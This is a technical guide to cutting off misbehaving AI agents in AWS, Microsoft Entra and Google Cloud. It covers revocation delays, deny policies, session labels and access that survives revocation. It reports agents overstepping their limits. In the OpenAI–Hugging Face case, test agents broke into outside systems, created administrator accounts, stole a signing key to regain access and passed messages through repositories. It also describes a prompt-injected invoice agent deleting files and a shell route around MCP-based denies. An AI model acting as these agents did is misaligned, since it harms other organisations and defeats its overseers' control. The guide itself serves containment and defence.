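Google closed Aikido's report as "won't fix". Leon understands Google's position to be that the delay is a known property of the system and not a security issue. Bitdefender, also relying on Aikido, reports that Google considered a fix infeasible. Both accounts of Google's reasoning are second-hand.

Leon answers that users expect a deleted key to stop working, and that Google tells them in the deletion dialog that it will. Users can't speed up the process or confirm when it has finished. Leon also argues that Google could solve the problem, since it revokes the newer Gemini keys and service account keys much faster at the same scale.

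The objection to the dialog is well founded, because the tests contradict the dialog's text. The comparison with other credentials is less conclusive. It shows that Google can build a key that it can revoke within about a minute, but not how hard it would be to change the older system.

Aikido sells security products and benefits from attention to problems like this one, which is a reason to want a second test. The method is simple, and anyone with a Google Cloud project could repeat it, but no independent replication appears to have been published. Help Net Security's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes* and Johnson's article relay Aikido's results without testing them.

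Google has since begun to replace standard keys in the Gemini API. Tech Dev Notes (2026) reproduces Google's documentation for the new "authorization keys", each of which belongs to a service account. Google processes requests made with the key under that account's identity, so disabling the account or adding a deny policy should also stop the key. A reply in the forum thread *My account generates only AQ. prefix API keys* identifies these as the "AQ." keys and confirms that Google AI Studio no longer creates the older type.

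On 19 June 2026 the Gemini API began rejecting unrestricted standard keys. Truffle Security (2026) reported that Google planned to end the API's support for all standard keys by September, but it is unclear whether Google met that date. The change would spare Gemini users the long deletion window by moving them to a different type of key, but it wouldn't speed up deletion of the standard keys that programs use with Maps and other services.

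### Deleting a key during an incident

Under Google's incident guide, the administrator creates a new key, updates every application that needs it and then deletes the old one. This avoids an outage, but the revocation window starts only when the old key is deleted. If updating the applications takes an hour, an old key with the median window keeps working for about 76 minutes.

In *Securing Your Gemini and Google API Keys*, a post on Google Cloud's blog, Yankulin recommends deleting a compromised key first. This order is better when an agent is doing serious harm. Google keeps deleted keys for 30 days, so an administrator can restore a key deleted by mistake. But Yankulin doesn't mention any delay before the deletion takes effect, and an administrator who follows the advice might assume that the key has already stopped working.

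Leon recommends treating deletion as a 30-minute operation, which adds a margin to the longest window Aikido observed. During that time, the administrator should watch for successful requests in the console's graph of traffic by credential. The graph combines rejected requests from all the project's deleted keys under the label `apikey:UNKNOWN`. A rise in these rejections may come from the agent, or from a forgotten program that still uses a key deleted months ago.

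## Cutting off one agent and leaving the others running

An administrator can cut off access at any level from a single action to a whole organisation. A narrow measure interrupts less work, but the administrator must be able to tell the faulty agent's requests from everyone else's. The table lists one method for each level. An AWS account corresponds roughly to an Azure subscription or a Google Cloud project.

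| Level | AWS | Microsoft | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | Deny the action on the role | Replace the agent's role with a narrower one | Deny the permission |
| One resource | Deny the agent in the resource's own policy | Delete the role assignment on that resource | Remove the agent's role on that resource |
| One session | Deny the session by its label | No equivalent for an application's token | Revoke the token, if it belongs to a user |
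| One agent | Deny everything to the agent's own role | Disable its agent identity | Name its agent identity in a deny policy |
| All agents of a kind | Deny requests that come through AWS's MCP servers | Disable the blueprint the agents share | Name all agents in a project in a deny policy |
| One account | Attach an SCP to the account | Delete the agents' role assignments in the subscription | Attach a deny policy to the project |
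| Whole organisation | Attach an SCP to the organisation | Block all agents with Conditional Access | Attach a deny policy to the organisation |

An administrator can also combine levels. For example, a policy on the invoice bucket can deny deletions to one session without changing the rest of that session's access.

### Twenty agents on one role

Suppose the company now runs twenty invoice agents on AWS under one role, `invoice-agents`, and the seventh starts deleting originals. Attaching AWSDenyAll to the role stops all twenty. Denying only `s3:DeleteObject` also affects all twenty, but they can still read invoices and enter amounts, and the only disruption is that duplicates pile up. The administrator can do this without knowing which agent is at fault, but an agent with broad permissions may find another way to destroy a file.

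To stop only the seventh agent, the administrator needs a label that distinguishes its session. The `aws:PrincipalArn` condition in the earlier bucket policy won't do, because it identifies the role and so matches all twenty. AWS has three labels for sessions, and the program that calls AssumeRole can set all of them:

```
aws sts assume-role \
  --role-arn arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/invoice-agents \
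  --role-session-name invoice-agent-07 \
  --source-identity invoice-agent-07 \
  --tags Key=Team,Value=accounts
```

| Label | Condition that tests it | When the session assumes another role |
|---|---|---|
| Source identity | `aws:SourceIdentity` | Stays the same |
| Session name | `aws:userid`, which joins the role's ID and the session name | Can change |
| Session tag | `aws:PrincipalTag/Team` | Carries over only if the caller marked the tag as transitive |

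Source identity is the best of the three for containment. According to AWS, nobody can change it during the session, and every request the session makes includes it. This policy on the role stops the seventh agent and leaves the other nineteen running:

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": {
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": "*",
    "Resource": "*",
    "Condition": {
      "StringEquals": {
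        "aws:SourceIdentity": "invoice-agent-07"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

Unlike a cut-off by session age, this deny also applies to any later session with the same source identity. A deny on a role doesn't apply to a second role that the agent has already assumed, but the source identity carries over to that role, so the administrator can put the same condition in an SCP that covers both roles.

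The company has to set up session labels in advance, because nobody can add a label to a session that has already begun. If the twenty sessions have no labels, the administrator can end them all and restart the nineteen healthy agents with labels, but this briefly interrupts those agents' work.

When agents get their credentials from a virtual machine, AWS uses the machine's identifier as the session name and sets no source identity. IAM can therefore tell agents on different machines apart by session name, but not agents on the same machine, because they share the same credentials.

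A label is also only as reliable as the program that sets it. AWS makes this point about session tags, which the caller of AssumeRole chooses. An agent that starts its own sessions could give the next one a different name, so a separate program should start each session and give the agent the credentials. If that program obtains separate credentials for each of the agent's tools, the administrator could deny the deletion tool's session and leave the reading tool working.

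### Requests through AWS's MCP servers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI software to outside tools. A program called an MCP server offers a list of tools, the agent picks one, and the server carries out the request. AWS runs several of these servers for its customers. AWS says one can call more than 15,000 AWS operations, and others are for particular services.

When a request passes through one of these servers, AWS adds two entries to the request context:

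- `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true for a request through any AWS-managed MCP server.
- `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` gives the server's name, such as `eks-mcp.amazonaws.com` for the server that manages Amazon EKS.

These marks are most useful when an agent and a person share credentials. A developer may let a coding assistant use her own AWS credentials, and IAM then treats the two as the same principal. If the assistant starts deleting files, denying everything to her role stops her work as well. This statement instead blocks deletions only when they come through an AWS-managed MCP server:

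```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": ["s3:DeleteObject", "s3:DeleteBucket"],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "Bool": {
      "aws:ViaAWSMCPService": "true"
    }
  }
}
```

AWS's documentation is clear about which requests carry the marks:

| Route of the request | Marked? |
|---|---|
| An MCP server that AWS manages | Yes, automatically |
| An MCP server that the company runs, including those AWS publishes for customers to install | No, but the company can change the server to add session tags |
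| A command or script that the agent runs itself | No |
| A person's direct request | No |

A caller can't forge the marks, because AWS adds them, but an agent can avoid them. AWS gives the example of an assistant with a shell, a tool that runs typed commands. The policy above blocks the assistant from deleting S3 objects through the MCP server, but the assistant can still delete them by running `aws s3 rm` in the shell with the developer's credentials. AWS recommends limiting the role's own permissions, which apply on both routes, and withholding general-purpose tools from agents that don't need them.

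The marks show that a request came through these servers, but not which agent sent it. An SCP that denies every marked request therefore stops all agents in the organisation that use the servers, whatever their roles. To stop only one developer's assistant, the administrator can add a second condition that matches the developer's session name, since a statement applies only when all its conditions match.

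Two mistakes are easy to make with these policies. The first is to rely on denying actions such as `aws-mcp:InvokeMcp`, which blocked the servers during their preview. AWS now warns that such denies "no longer have any effect", so an emergency policy that relies on them would do nothing. The second is to block people's direct requests as well. One AWS example denies EKS operations whenever the server's name is not that of the EKS server, but a negative condition like this also matches requests with no server name, including those people make directly. AWS's later guidance avoids this by also requiring `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` to be true.

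### One agent or its whole blueprint in Entra

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives each agent its own identity, a special form of service principal. Entra creates these identities from an agent identity blueprint, a template that also holds the credentials. Microsoft explains that an agent identity has no credentials of its own and relies on the blueprint to obtain tokens. If the company had made its twenty invoice agents from one blueprint, each would have its own identity and could have its own permissions.

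Disabling one agent identity stops Entra from issuing it tokens and blocks users from accessing it, according to *Manage Agent Identities End User* (2026). The other nineteen agents keep running. Disabling their shared blueprint prevents all twenty from authenticating, as Microsoft notes. Neither step revokes tokens already issued, so the administrator should also delete the relevant role assignments in Azure.

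Disabling an agent's identity is usually enough if the problem is that agent's behaviour, but not if somebody has stolen the blueprint's credential, because the thief can use it to act as any of the other nineteen agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) warns that anyone who can add a credential to a blueprint can take over all its agents, including those in other companies' tenants.

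A blueprint can also create new agent identities, which can inherit permissions granted to the blueprint. If the faulty agent's software can use the blueprint's credential, it could replace its disabled identity with a new one that has much of the same access. Microsoft states that nobody can revoke the blueprint's permission to create identities, and that the only way to stop it from creating them is to disable or remove the blueprint's principal (its presence in a particular tenant).

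Many companies will use agents built from a supplier's blueprint, with the credentials in the supplier's tenant, where the customer can't see or remove them. The customer can still disable the agent identities or the blueprint principal in its own tenant. The supplier has to be more careful, because disabling a shared blueprint everywhere can make other customers' agents fail. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, an independent log of changes to Microsoft's documentation with AI-written summaries, reports that the button that does this is labelled "Disable in all tenants".

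An agent's sponsor, the employee accountable for it, may be the one who notices the problem. The sponsor can disable the agent, but only an owner or an administrator can enable it again. This makes sense in an emergency because a mistaken stop does less harm than a mistaken restart. In July 2026, Datadog Security Labs wrote that administrators could disable agents only through the Entra admin website, which made the stop harder to automate.

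Deleting a blueprint in Entra, unlike disabling it, also deletes all the agent identities made from it. Microsoft allows 30 days to restore them.

### What Conditional Access can block

Conditional Access can block agents without changing their identities. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* gives three policies for temporarily blocking every agent: one blocks agent identities, one blocks the user accounts that some agents have, and one stops people from signing in to agents. A company needs all three because each covers a different kind of access.

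The policies have several limits:

- They apply when Entra issues or renews a token, so they have no effect on an agent that uses an API key.
- For agent identities, Microsoft's *Target agent identities in Conditional Access policies* lists one condition, the agent's risk level, and one possible response, which is to block access.
- A policy for agent identities doesn't cover an agent's separate user account, even if the administrator selects the blueprint. A policy for "all users" doesn't cover that account either.
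- The administrator can't select agents' user accounts by group membership.
- They don't work while security defaults, Entra's basic protection settings, are on.
- They require an Agent 365 licence or a package that includes one, as well as an Entra licence.

Some agents have no agent identity. Older versions of Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's tools for building agents, could register agents as ordinary service principals, which the policy for agent identities doesn't cover. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* reports that Microsoft began migrating Copilot Studio agents automatically in September 2026. Until a company has checked its own agents, it shouldn't assume that blocking "all agent identities" stops every agent.

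The risk condition can single out one agent. The company prepares a policy that blocks high-risk agents, and an administrator can then confirm that an agent is compromised, which Microsoft lists as one of the signals that determine an agent's risk. However, in July 2026 Datadog Security Labs quoted a statement in Microsoft's documentation that all risk detections for agents were offline. A company that wants to rely on this method should first test whether marking an agent as compromised blocks it.

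A more dependable preparation is a policy that blocks every agent except those on an approved list. Microsoft lets the administrator exempt individual identities, whole blueprints or agents with a chosen attribute. Removing the faulty agent's exemption blocks its next token request. This blocks that agent alone only if its exemption is individual, because an exemption for the blueprint covers all twenty agents.

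### Google's Agent Identity

Google Cloud's Agent Identity, generally available since 22 April 2026, ties an identity to the resource that hosts the agent. It works for agents on Google's Agent Runtime, Gemini Enterprise and Cloud Run. Google Cloud contrasts it with a service account in several ways:

| | Service account | Agent Identity |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing | Many programs can use one account | One agent per identity by default |
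| Impersonation | Another principal can act as the account, if it has permission | Not possible |
| Long-lived keys | Developers can create them | Not available |
| Stolen access token | Usually works for whoever has it | Works only with the agent's own certificate, by default |

The certificate helps only against theft. Each agent is also a separate principal, which helps with containment because a deny policy can name only the seventh invoice agent. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* also gives identifiers that cover all agents in a project or an organisation, so the administrator can widen the policy by changing one line.

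An administrator should check Google's sample deny policy before copying it. The accompanying text says that it stops agents from creating or deleting storage buckets, but the first permission the policy denies is for creating IAM roles. An agent under this policy could still create buckets if its roles allow it.

A deny that names one agent can also stop working without warning. If someone deletes an agent and redeploys it, even with identical code, Google gives the replacement a new identity. Neither the old deny nor the roles granted to the old agent by name apply to the replacement, but it immediately has every role the company has granted to all agents in the project. Google recommends granting common permissions to all agents and sensitive ones individually, which limits the damage. Updating the agent's code without deleting its host keeps the identity, so the deny stays in force.

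Companies can also use agent identities in service perimeters, which are part of a Google Cloud product called VPC Service Controls. A service perimeter surrounds a group of projects and blocks requests that cross its boundary unless an ingress rule (for incoming requests) or an egress rule (for outgoing requests) allows them. According to Google Cloud, support for naming agents in both kinds of rule became generally available on 14 August 2026.

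Suppose the invoices are inside a perimeter and an ingress rule admits three agents from another project, including the seventh agent. Removing the seventh agent from the rule stops it from reaching the invoices, but the other two can still reach them and the seventh keeps its access in its own project. If the rule instead admits all agents in that project, the administrator has to rewrite it to name the ones that should stay. A perimeter rule cannot stop an agent that works entirely inside the perimeter, because its requests never cross the boundary.

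### When an agent acts for a user

With delegated access, an agent uses a person's authority. In Microsoft's version, the agent exchanges an employee's sign-in token for a new one that lets it access, for example, her mailbox. The employee remains the new token's subject (the identity it represents), so, according to Microsoft, Conditional Access applies the policies for users and groups, not those for agent identities.

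A faulty agent may therefore still read employees' mail after an administrator blocks it with a policy for agent identities. The policy is designed to cover only what the agent does under its own identity. The table shows who can still get new tokens after each measure.

| Measure | Employee's own work | Agent acting for that employee | Agent acting for others | Agent acting as itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
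| Conditional Access policy that blocks the agent identity | Continues | Continues | Continues | Stops |
| Disabling the agent identity | Continues | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Disabling the employee's account | Stops | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| Conditional Access policy that stops all users from signing in to agents | Continues | Stops | Stops | Continues |

Disabling the agent identity is the most precise way to stop one agent completely. Microsoft says that users can then no longer access the agent and Entra no longer issues it tokens. This implies that delegated access stops too, but a company should test this with its own agents. The sign-in policy is much broader, since Microsoft's template covers every user and every agent.

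Revoking the employee's access causes the most disruption for what it achieves. She loses her email, files and applications, and any other agents working for her stop too, while the faulty agent continues to work for everyone else. If it serves 200 employees, the administrator would have to interrupt all 200 to stop it this way. Revoking their sessions without disabling their accounts is less disruptive, but an employee who signs in again and reopens the agent restores its access. Revoking the employee's access makes sense when the account itself is compromised, or when the agent has no identity that the administrator can disable.

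A company that runs its own service can also program it to refuse delegated tokens that name the faulty agent while accepting the employee's other requests. This is possible because the delegated token identifies the agent as well as the employee.

Google separates the agent from the employee with its Agent Identity auth manager, which stores the credentials that agents use with outside tools such as GitHub. An agent must prove its own identity to the auth manager before it can use an employee's authorisation, and that authorisation can be revoked without disabling the employee's Google account. When the agent works through Google's Agent Gateway and Gemini Enterprise, the gateway handles the employee's credential and the agent never has a copy. In other arrangements, the agent may already hold a token that the outside tool still accepts after the authorisation is revoked.

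### Agents that start other agents

An agent may hand part of its work to sub-agents, which can keep running after the administrator stops the agent that started them. Whether one command stops them all depends on whose credentials they use.

If the seventh invoice agent passes its AWS credentials to three sub-agents, all four share one IAM session, so the administrator can't deny access to one without stopping the others. If each sub-agent instead uses those credentials to assume its own role, they all inherit the source identity `invoice-agent-07` but can have different session names. The administrator can then deny the source identity to stop the whole group, provided the policy covers every role they use, or deny one session name to stop a single sub-agent.

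In Entra, when an administrator disables an agent's identity, any sub-agents it started that have their own identities keep running. If the whole group was made from one blueprint, the administrator can stop it by blocking that blueprint, but this also stops unrelated agents made from the same blueprint. A company could avoid this by giving each group of agents that work together its own blueprint.

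On Google Cloud, the identity belongs to the resource that hosts the agent. Sub-agents inside that resource share the identity, so denying that identity access stops them all. A sub-agent on a separate resource has its own identity and needs a separate deny.

### When the narrow measure is worth the risk

Stopping one agent spares the other nineteen, but it fails if the administrator has picked the wrong one. Let *p* be the chance that harm continues after the narrow measure, *H* the cost of that harm per hour, and *W* the cost per hour of interrupting one healthy agent. The expected costs per hour are:

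```
narrow: p x H
broad:  19 x W
```

Suppose the deletions cost $10,000 an hour and an idle agent costs $50. Stopping all twenty agents wastes $950 an hour, so stopping only the seventh is better if *p* is below 9.5 per cent. Denying deletions to all twenty may cost only $5 an hour for each healthy agent, or $95 in total, and stopping only the seventh is then better if *p* is below about 1 per cent. These figures are invented, but a narrow restriction on every agent is often better than stopping one completely.

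The chance of error depends partly on what the logs record. AWS's activity log, CloudTrail, records which MCP server made a request, but only if the company has turned on logging for data events beforehand. Entra's audit log has a field that shows whether an agent was involved. Google Cloud's logs show both the agent and the user when an agent acts for someone, and only the agent when it acts for itself.

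Even with accurate logs, the administrator may cut off too few agents. All twenty invoice agents use the same model and instructions, and several may read the invoice with the planted instruction. The seventh agent may just have been the first to read it. In that case, *p* is high even though the administrator has identified the right session, because the next agent is about to do the same thing.

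A company with labelled sessions can also reverse the policy to deny access to everything except the agents it has cleared. On AWS, the administrator replaces `StringEquals` with `StringNotEquals` in the source identity policy and lists the cleared agents. The policy then also blocks any session without a source identity, so an agent can't avoid it by starting an unlabelled session. But if the administrator forgets to list another program that uses the role, the policy blocks that program too.

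## Access that survives a revocation

After an administrator attaches AWSDenyAll to the invoice agent's role, AWS refuses almost everything the agent tries to do through that role. But by then the agent may have spent months working in the account. During normal work, it may have read a database password, created a user for a script, scheduled a nightly job or emailed a supplier a link to a file. Some of these keep working under another identity, and others involve no IAM check.

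| What can remain | Example | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Other credentials the agent received or read | A database password in a configuration file | Replacing the credential where it is accepted |
| Identities and grants created while it had access | A user the agent set up for an export script | Disabling or removing each one |
| Jobs and machines under other identities | A nightly function with its own role | Stopping the job and blocking its role |
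| Signed links to stored files | A download link in an email to a supplier | Depends on the provider and the signing key |
| Open database connections | A connection to the accounts database | Closing the connection in the database |
| Accounts with outside services | A login to bookkeeping software | Revoking the login at that service |

### Credentials, identities and jobs

A secret that the agent has read may still be in a file on its machine or in the text its model is processing. Denying the agent access to the company's secret store stops it from reading more secrets, but somebody has to replace each one it already has.

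The number of secrets a company has to replace depends on whether the agent's reads were logged. Suppose the agent had permission to read 40 secrets but read only three. Without a record of the reads, the company has to replace all 40 instead of just those three, and each replacement may break a program that still uses the old value. AWS logs reads from Secrets Manager, its secret store, by default. On Google Cloud and Azure, the company has to turn on this kind of logging beforehand.

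The agent may also have credentials for a different identity from the one the administrator blocked. The AWS re:Post question *Temp credentials still valid despite deleted the s3 access grant* describes a user who gave a role read access to part of a bucket through S3 Access Grants, which issues temporary credentials for stored files. The user obtained one-hour credentials, then deleted the grant and attached a session-revocation policy to the role, but the credentials kept working until the hour was up.

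According to the main answer, which an AWS support engineer reviewed, deleting a grant only stops new credentials from being issued, and the revocation policy may have been slow to propagate or had the wrong cut-off time. A likelier explanation is that S3 Access Grants issues credentials from a role the company registers for the storage location, so a deny on the caller's role doesn't affect them. If so, the answer's advice to add an explicit deny to the caller's role would also fail. The administrator would need to put the deny on the registered role, or deny that role in the bucket's policy.

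Identities and grants that the agent created also survive the revocation. On AWS, these include users, access keys, roles, and resource policies that give another account access. In Entra, they include application secrets, application owners, and consent grants, which record what an organisation has allowed an application to do. On Google Cloud, they include service account keys, API keys, and entries in allow policies. The administrator can find most of them by searching the audit log for everything the agent's identity changed, and then for everything the new identities changed.

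A job or machine usually runs under its own identity, so blocking the agent that started it doesn't stop it. A nightly function keeps running until somebody removes its schedule, and a run already in progress has to be stopped separately. The agent may also have left tasks in a queue for another program to carry out. All three providers require a specific permission to attach an existing identity to a machine, such as `iam:PassRole` on AWS, so a company can limit this problem in advance by withholding that permission from the agent.

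### Signed links to stored files

A signed link is a web address that includes a signature, and anyone who has the address can use it without logging in. The invoice agent might send one to a supplier who needs a copy of a scan. Whether the link still works after a revocation depends on which key was used to sign it.

| Link | If the signer loses permission | Latest expiry | Ways to cancel it early |
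|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon S3 presigned URL | Stops working | 7 days, or when the signer's credentials expire if sooner | Deny the signer, or deactivate its key |
| Amazon CloudFront signed URL | Keeps working | Any date the signer chose | Remove the public key from CloudFront |
| Azure user delegation SAS | Stops working after a caching delay | 7 days | Delete the signer's role assignment, or revoke the delegation keys |
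| Azure service SAS | Keeps working | Any date the signer chose | Regenerate the account key, or delete the link's stored access policy if it has one |
| Azure account SAS | Keeps working | Any date the signer chose | Regenerate the account key |
| Google Cloud Storage signed URL | Stops working | 7 days | Remove the signer's role, or disable its service account |

S3 treats a request through a presigned link as a request from the signer and checks the signer's current permissions. Attaching AWSDenyAll to the agent's role stops its links once the policy takes effect. Denying sessions that started before a cut-off time also stops links signed in those sessions, and they stay blocked even if the agent later starts a new session. If the agent signs a seven-day link with a session that has one hour left, the link lasts one hour. S3 checks a link when a download begins, so a large download already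 in progress may still finish.

CloudFront, AWS's content delivery network, checks signed links without using IAM. The company creates its own key pair and gives CloudFront the public key, and CloudFront accepts any unexpired link with a matching signature. If the agent had access to the private key, the company has to replace the pair, which breaks every other link signed with the old key.

Azure calls its signed links shared access signatures (SAS). A user delegation SAS depends on the Entra identity of whoever requested the signing key, so Azure can refuse it when that identity loses its role. The other two types are signed with the storage account's key. An agent that has read this key could sign a link that expires in 2028, and the link would keep working after an administrator deleted all the agent's role assignments.

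Each Azure storage account has two account keys, and an administrator who doesn't know which one signed a link has to regenerate both. The company can also turn off account-key access for the whole storage account. This blocks service and account links, along with every program that still uses the keys.

Google Cloud Storage checks the permissions of the service account that created a signed link, so blocking the account should also stop its links. If Google holds the signing key, as it does for an agent on a Google virtual machine, Google's tools limit links to 12 hours because the key might not stay valid for longer.

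Nobody can make a complete list of signed links from a cloud's logs. A program can sign a link on its own machine without sending a request, so there may be no record until somebody uses the link. An inventory therefore has to list the keys that can sign links.

### Open database connections

Many databases check a login only when a program connects. On Amazon RDS, AWS's managed database service, a program can log in with an IAM token that is valid for 15 minutes, but the connection it opens can stay open after the token expires. If the invoice agent connects at 14:00 and the administrator removes its permission to log in at 14:20, the agent can still read and change records at 16:00 over the same connection.

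Azure's managed databases accept Entra tokens in much the same way, and Google's Cloud SQL accepts Google access tokens. In each case, removing the identity's access stops new logins, but administrators shouldn't expect a lost permission, an expired token or a replaced key to end a connection that is already open. Azure SQL Database rechecks password logins at least every 10 hours, but that is far too slow for containment.

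Software often keeps database connections open for hours to avoid logging in repeatedly, so an agent may have several open without any instruction from its model. A database administrator has to block the agent's database user and then close its connections from inside the database. If several programs share that user, the administrator also has to identify the agent's connections, usually by network address.

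If the agent logs in with an ordinary database password, changing its cloud permissions doesn't even stop new logins. Services such as Amazon DynamoDB don't have this problem, because IAM checks every read and write.

### Accounts with outside services

An agent may also have logins to services that other companies run, such as a code repository or a payment system. A cloud administrator can delete the company's stored copy of a login, but only the outside service can make the login stop working. The company therefore needs to know who can revoke the agent's access to each account and how to reach them outside working hours.

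The agent may also have obtained access that nobody gave it. In the Hugging Face breach described below, OpenAI's agents used credentials they found exposed on the internet. According to The Decoder, this affected four accounts on four outside services, and two had read-only access. These accounts would not have been on a company's list of the logins it issued.

### Authority over permissions

An identity that can edit IAM may be able to reverse a restriction before it takes full effect. The best defence is to withhold that authority before the agent starts work. An agent that processes invoices, for example, doesn't need to edit policies, create users or keys, assign roles or add credentials to applications.

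Companies often grant this authority unintentionally as part of a broad role. In Azure, for example, the Owner role includes the right to assign roles, while the Contributor role doesn't. Limiting permissions can also contain an intruder. Microsoft (2026) describes an intrusion in which a group it calls Storm-2949 tried to add credentials to a service principal but failed because it lacked permission.

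Some agents need part of this authority. For example, an agent that sets up new systems has to create roles for them. On AWS, the company can give the agent's role a permissions boundary, a policy that caps what a role can do, and let the agent create only roles with the same boundary. This limits what the new roles can do, but still leaves more identities to check after an incident.

The administrator should also place the deny at a level the agent can't change. On AWS that usually means a service control policy, which the company manages from outside the agent's account. On Google Cloud it means a deny policy on the organisation, provided the agent doesn't have the Deny Admin role. Azure doesn't let customers create deny assignments directly, so the administrator has to remove the agent's roles and make sure it can't assign roles at the same scope or above. Disabling the agent's service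 principal in Entra adds protection, because even the Owner role on an Azure subscription gives no authority over Entra.

Ordinary automation can also undo a restriction. Many companies copy user accounts from Active Directory, Microsoft's older directory software, into Entra. Huntress' *Closing the Gap* warns that if a responder disables such an account only in Entra, the next synchronisation often enables it again, sometimes within seconds. Huntress, a security company, published this to promote a feature that addresses the problem. A deployment tool that reapplies saved policies could similarly restore an agent's permissions. The responder has to change the original record as well as the cloud copy.

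### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent that Salesloft sells for business websites. Customers connected it to other services, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales records. In August 2025 intruders stole the OAuth tokens for these connections and used them to copy customers' data. The intruders used Drift's credentials, not its AI model, so this case shows the credential problem but doesn't involve an autonomous agent.

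Salesloft stored the tokens in its own AWS environment. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) points out that a compromise of that environment therefore also exposed customers' Salesforce data. Customers could cancel the connection in Salesforce, but they could not control Salesloft's copy of the token.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all active tokens for Drift's connection to Salesforce, but this was not enough. In a 28 August update to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported that the intruders had also compromised tokens for Drift's email connection. They advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Google then revoked the email tokens. Customers also had to replace any passwords and keys in the Salesforce records that the intruders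 had copied, because revoking Drift's tokens did not invalidate them.

Mandiant, Google's incident response company, investigated the breach for Salesloft and found that the intruders had been in Salesloft's account on GitHub, a code storage service, between March and June and had added a guest user. ITPro's *Salesloft Drift hackers had access to company GitHub account for months* reports that Salesloft then asked Mandiant to verify the separation between the Drift and Salesloft systems. Mandiant's confirmation covered only the supplier's side. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft still hadn't explained how the intruders got into the GitHub account or the AWS environment, so customers had little basis for judging whether anything else was at risk.

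### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

AI agents carried out this breach without instructions from a human intruder. They were taking internal cybersecurity tests at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for material that would help them pass.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents had a shared credential for Artifactory, a program OpenAI ran to supply them with software packages, and gained administrator access to it. They also used Hugging Face users' credentials that were exposed online and then obtained credentials for Hugging Face's own systems. Artifactory keeps its own list of users, so blocking a cloud role wouldn't by itself have removed the administrator accounts the agents created there.

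| Date | What OpenAI did | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| 5 July | Took the compromised Artifactory system offline and revoked the agents' credentials | The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet the next day |
| 20 July | Stopped the tests and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created | Other work with the same family of models continued |
| 23 July | Reported all work with that family shut down | One little-used version of the model was still running |
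| 29 July | Found and shut down that version | OpenAI reports no further versions |

The clearest failure came from Artifactory's signing key, which agents obtained on 13 July during the attack on Hugging Face. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found a copy the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Anyone with such a key can produce new valid tokens, so cancelling individual tokens doesn't help until the owner replaces the key. Blocking only the original agents would not have been enough either, because the agents that found the copy had taken no part in the theft.

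In the first hours of 20 July, responders also terminated six groups of containers the agents had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories they were using to exchange messages. OpenAI chose to rebuild the compromised cluster, database and storage rather than assume it had found every change. That is sensible when an agent has had administrator access, because the agent could have changed almost anything, including the records investigators would check.

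Hugging Face had to contain the breach on its own systems. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the activity before the two companies made contact. When OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials on 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI could not have confirmed this as reliably on its own, because Hugging Face ran the systems that accepted those credentials.

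OpenAI also brought in CrowdStrike to validate its main findings. Even so, OpenAI found the last running version of the model six days after reporting that all the work had stopped. A report that everything has been shut down is reliable only if it is based on a complete list of what was running.

### ConnectWise Cloud Backup, October 2026

ConnectWise sells software to the IT firms that many smaller companies hire. Its Cloud Backup service copied customers' email and files from Microsoft 365 through an application identity in each customer's Entra tenant. In October 2026 intruders obtained this identity's credential, which worked in every tenant that had approved the application.

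In this case, Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026) quotes Microsoft as saying that AI agents "operating on behalf of the threat actor" used the stolen identities to sign in to customers' tenants. The group, which Microsoft links to China, tried to reach more than 2,250 tenants, making 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute. Revoking the application's access therefore also cut off outside agents that were using it.

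Huntress, which monitors many of the affected companies, confirmed unauthorised access to at least 162 tenants, according to Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026). The main wave of sign-ins lasted from 06:13 to 08:34 UTC on 15 October. *Latest Advisories* (2026), ConnectWise's log of the incident, records that the company disabled seven application identities and revoked their certificates at 07:00 UTC on 17 October, almost two days after that wave ended. ConnectWise finished resetting all accounts and credentials in the affected backup environment on 19 October.

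ConnectWise warned customers that tokens already issued might still work until they expired. It also said that disabling its applications "does not reverse changes previously made inside a tenant". Huntress had already found such a change in one tenant, where a ConnectWise application gave itself administrator rights. Within about five minutes, somebody used it to add new credentials, valid until 2028, to two unrelated applications, one of them Huntress's own. ITPro's *ConnectWise breach* reports that Huntress later described similar changes in two tenants.

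iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026) reports that Huntress found and removed the rogue credential. ConnectWise couldn't have done this itself, because it had no access to customers' audit logs and couldn't tell which tenants the intruders had changed. Each customer, or the IT firm acting for it, had to check its own tenant.

The results of these checks were not easy to interpret. Huntress also saw ConnectWise applications give themselves administrator roles in about 50 organisations, but technical details suggested that this was ConnectWise's own automation. ConnectWise hadn't confirmed this when Help Net Security reported it. An investigator who found such a role in the log would have needed someone who knew the product to tell them whether it was legitimate.

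Customers also had little time to check their logs. Entra normally keeps sign-in and audit records for seven days on its free plan and 30 days on its P1 and P2 plans. Unless a customer had exported them, records of the sign-ins on 15 October would have disappeared around 22 October on the free plan and 14 November on the paid ones, before ConnectWise finished restoring its service on 19 November. But a customer whose logs had expired could still find an added credential by comparing the credentials in the application's settings with an approved list.

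The revocation stopped backups for legitimate users on 17 October. Backups began to resume on 28 October, through a new application that each customer had to approve. Restoring the old application would have been quicker, but ConnectWise told customers to leave it disabled. Approving the new one didn't remove anything the intruders had added elsewhere, so customers still had to complete their reviews.

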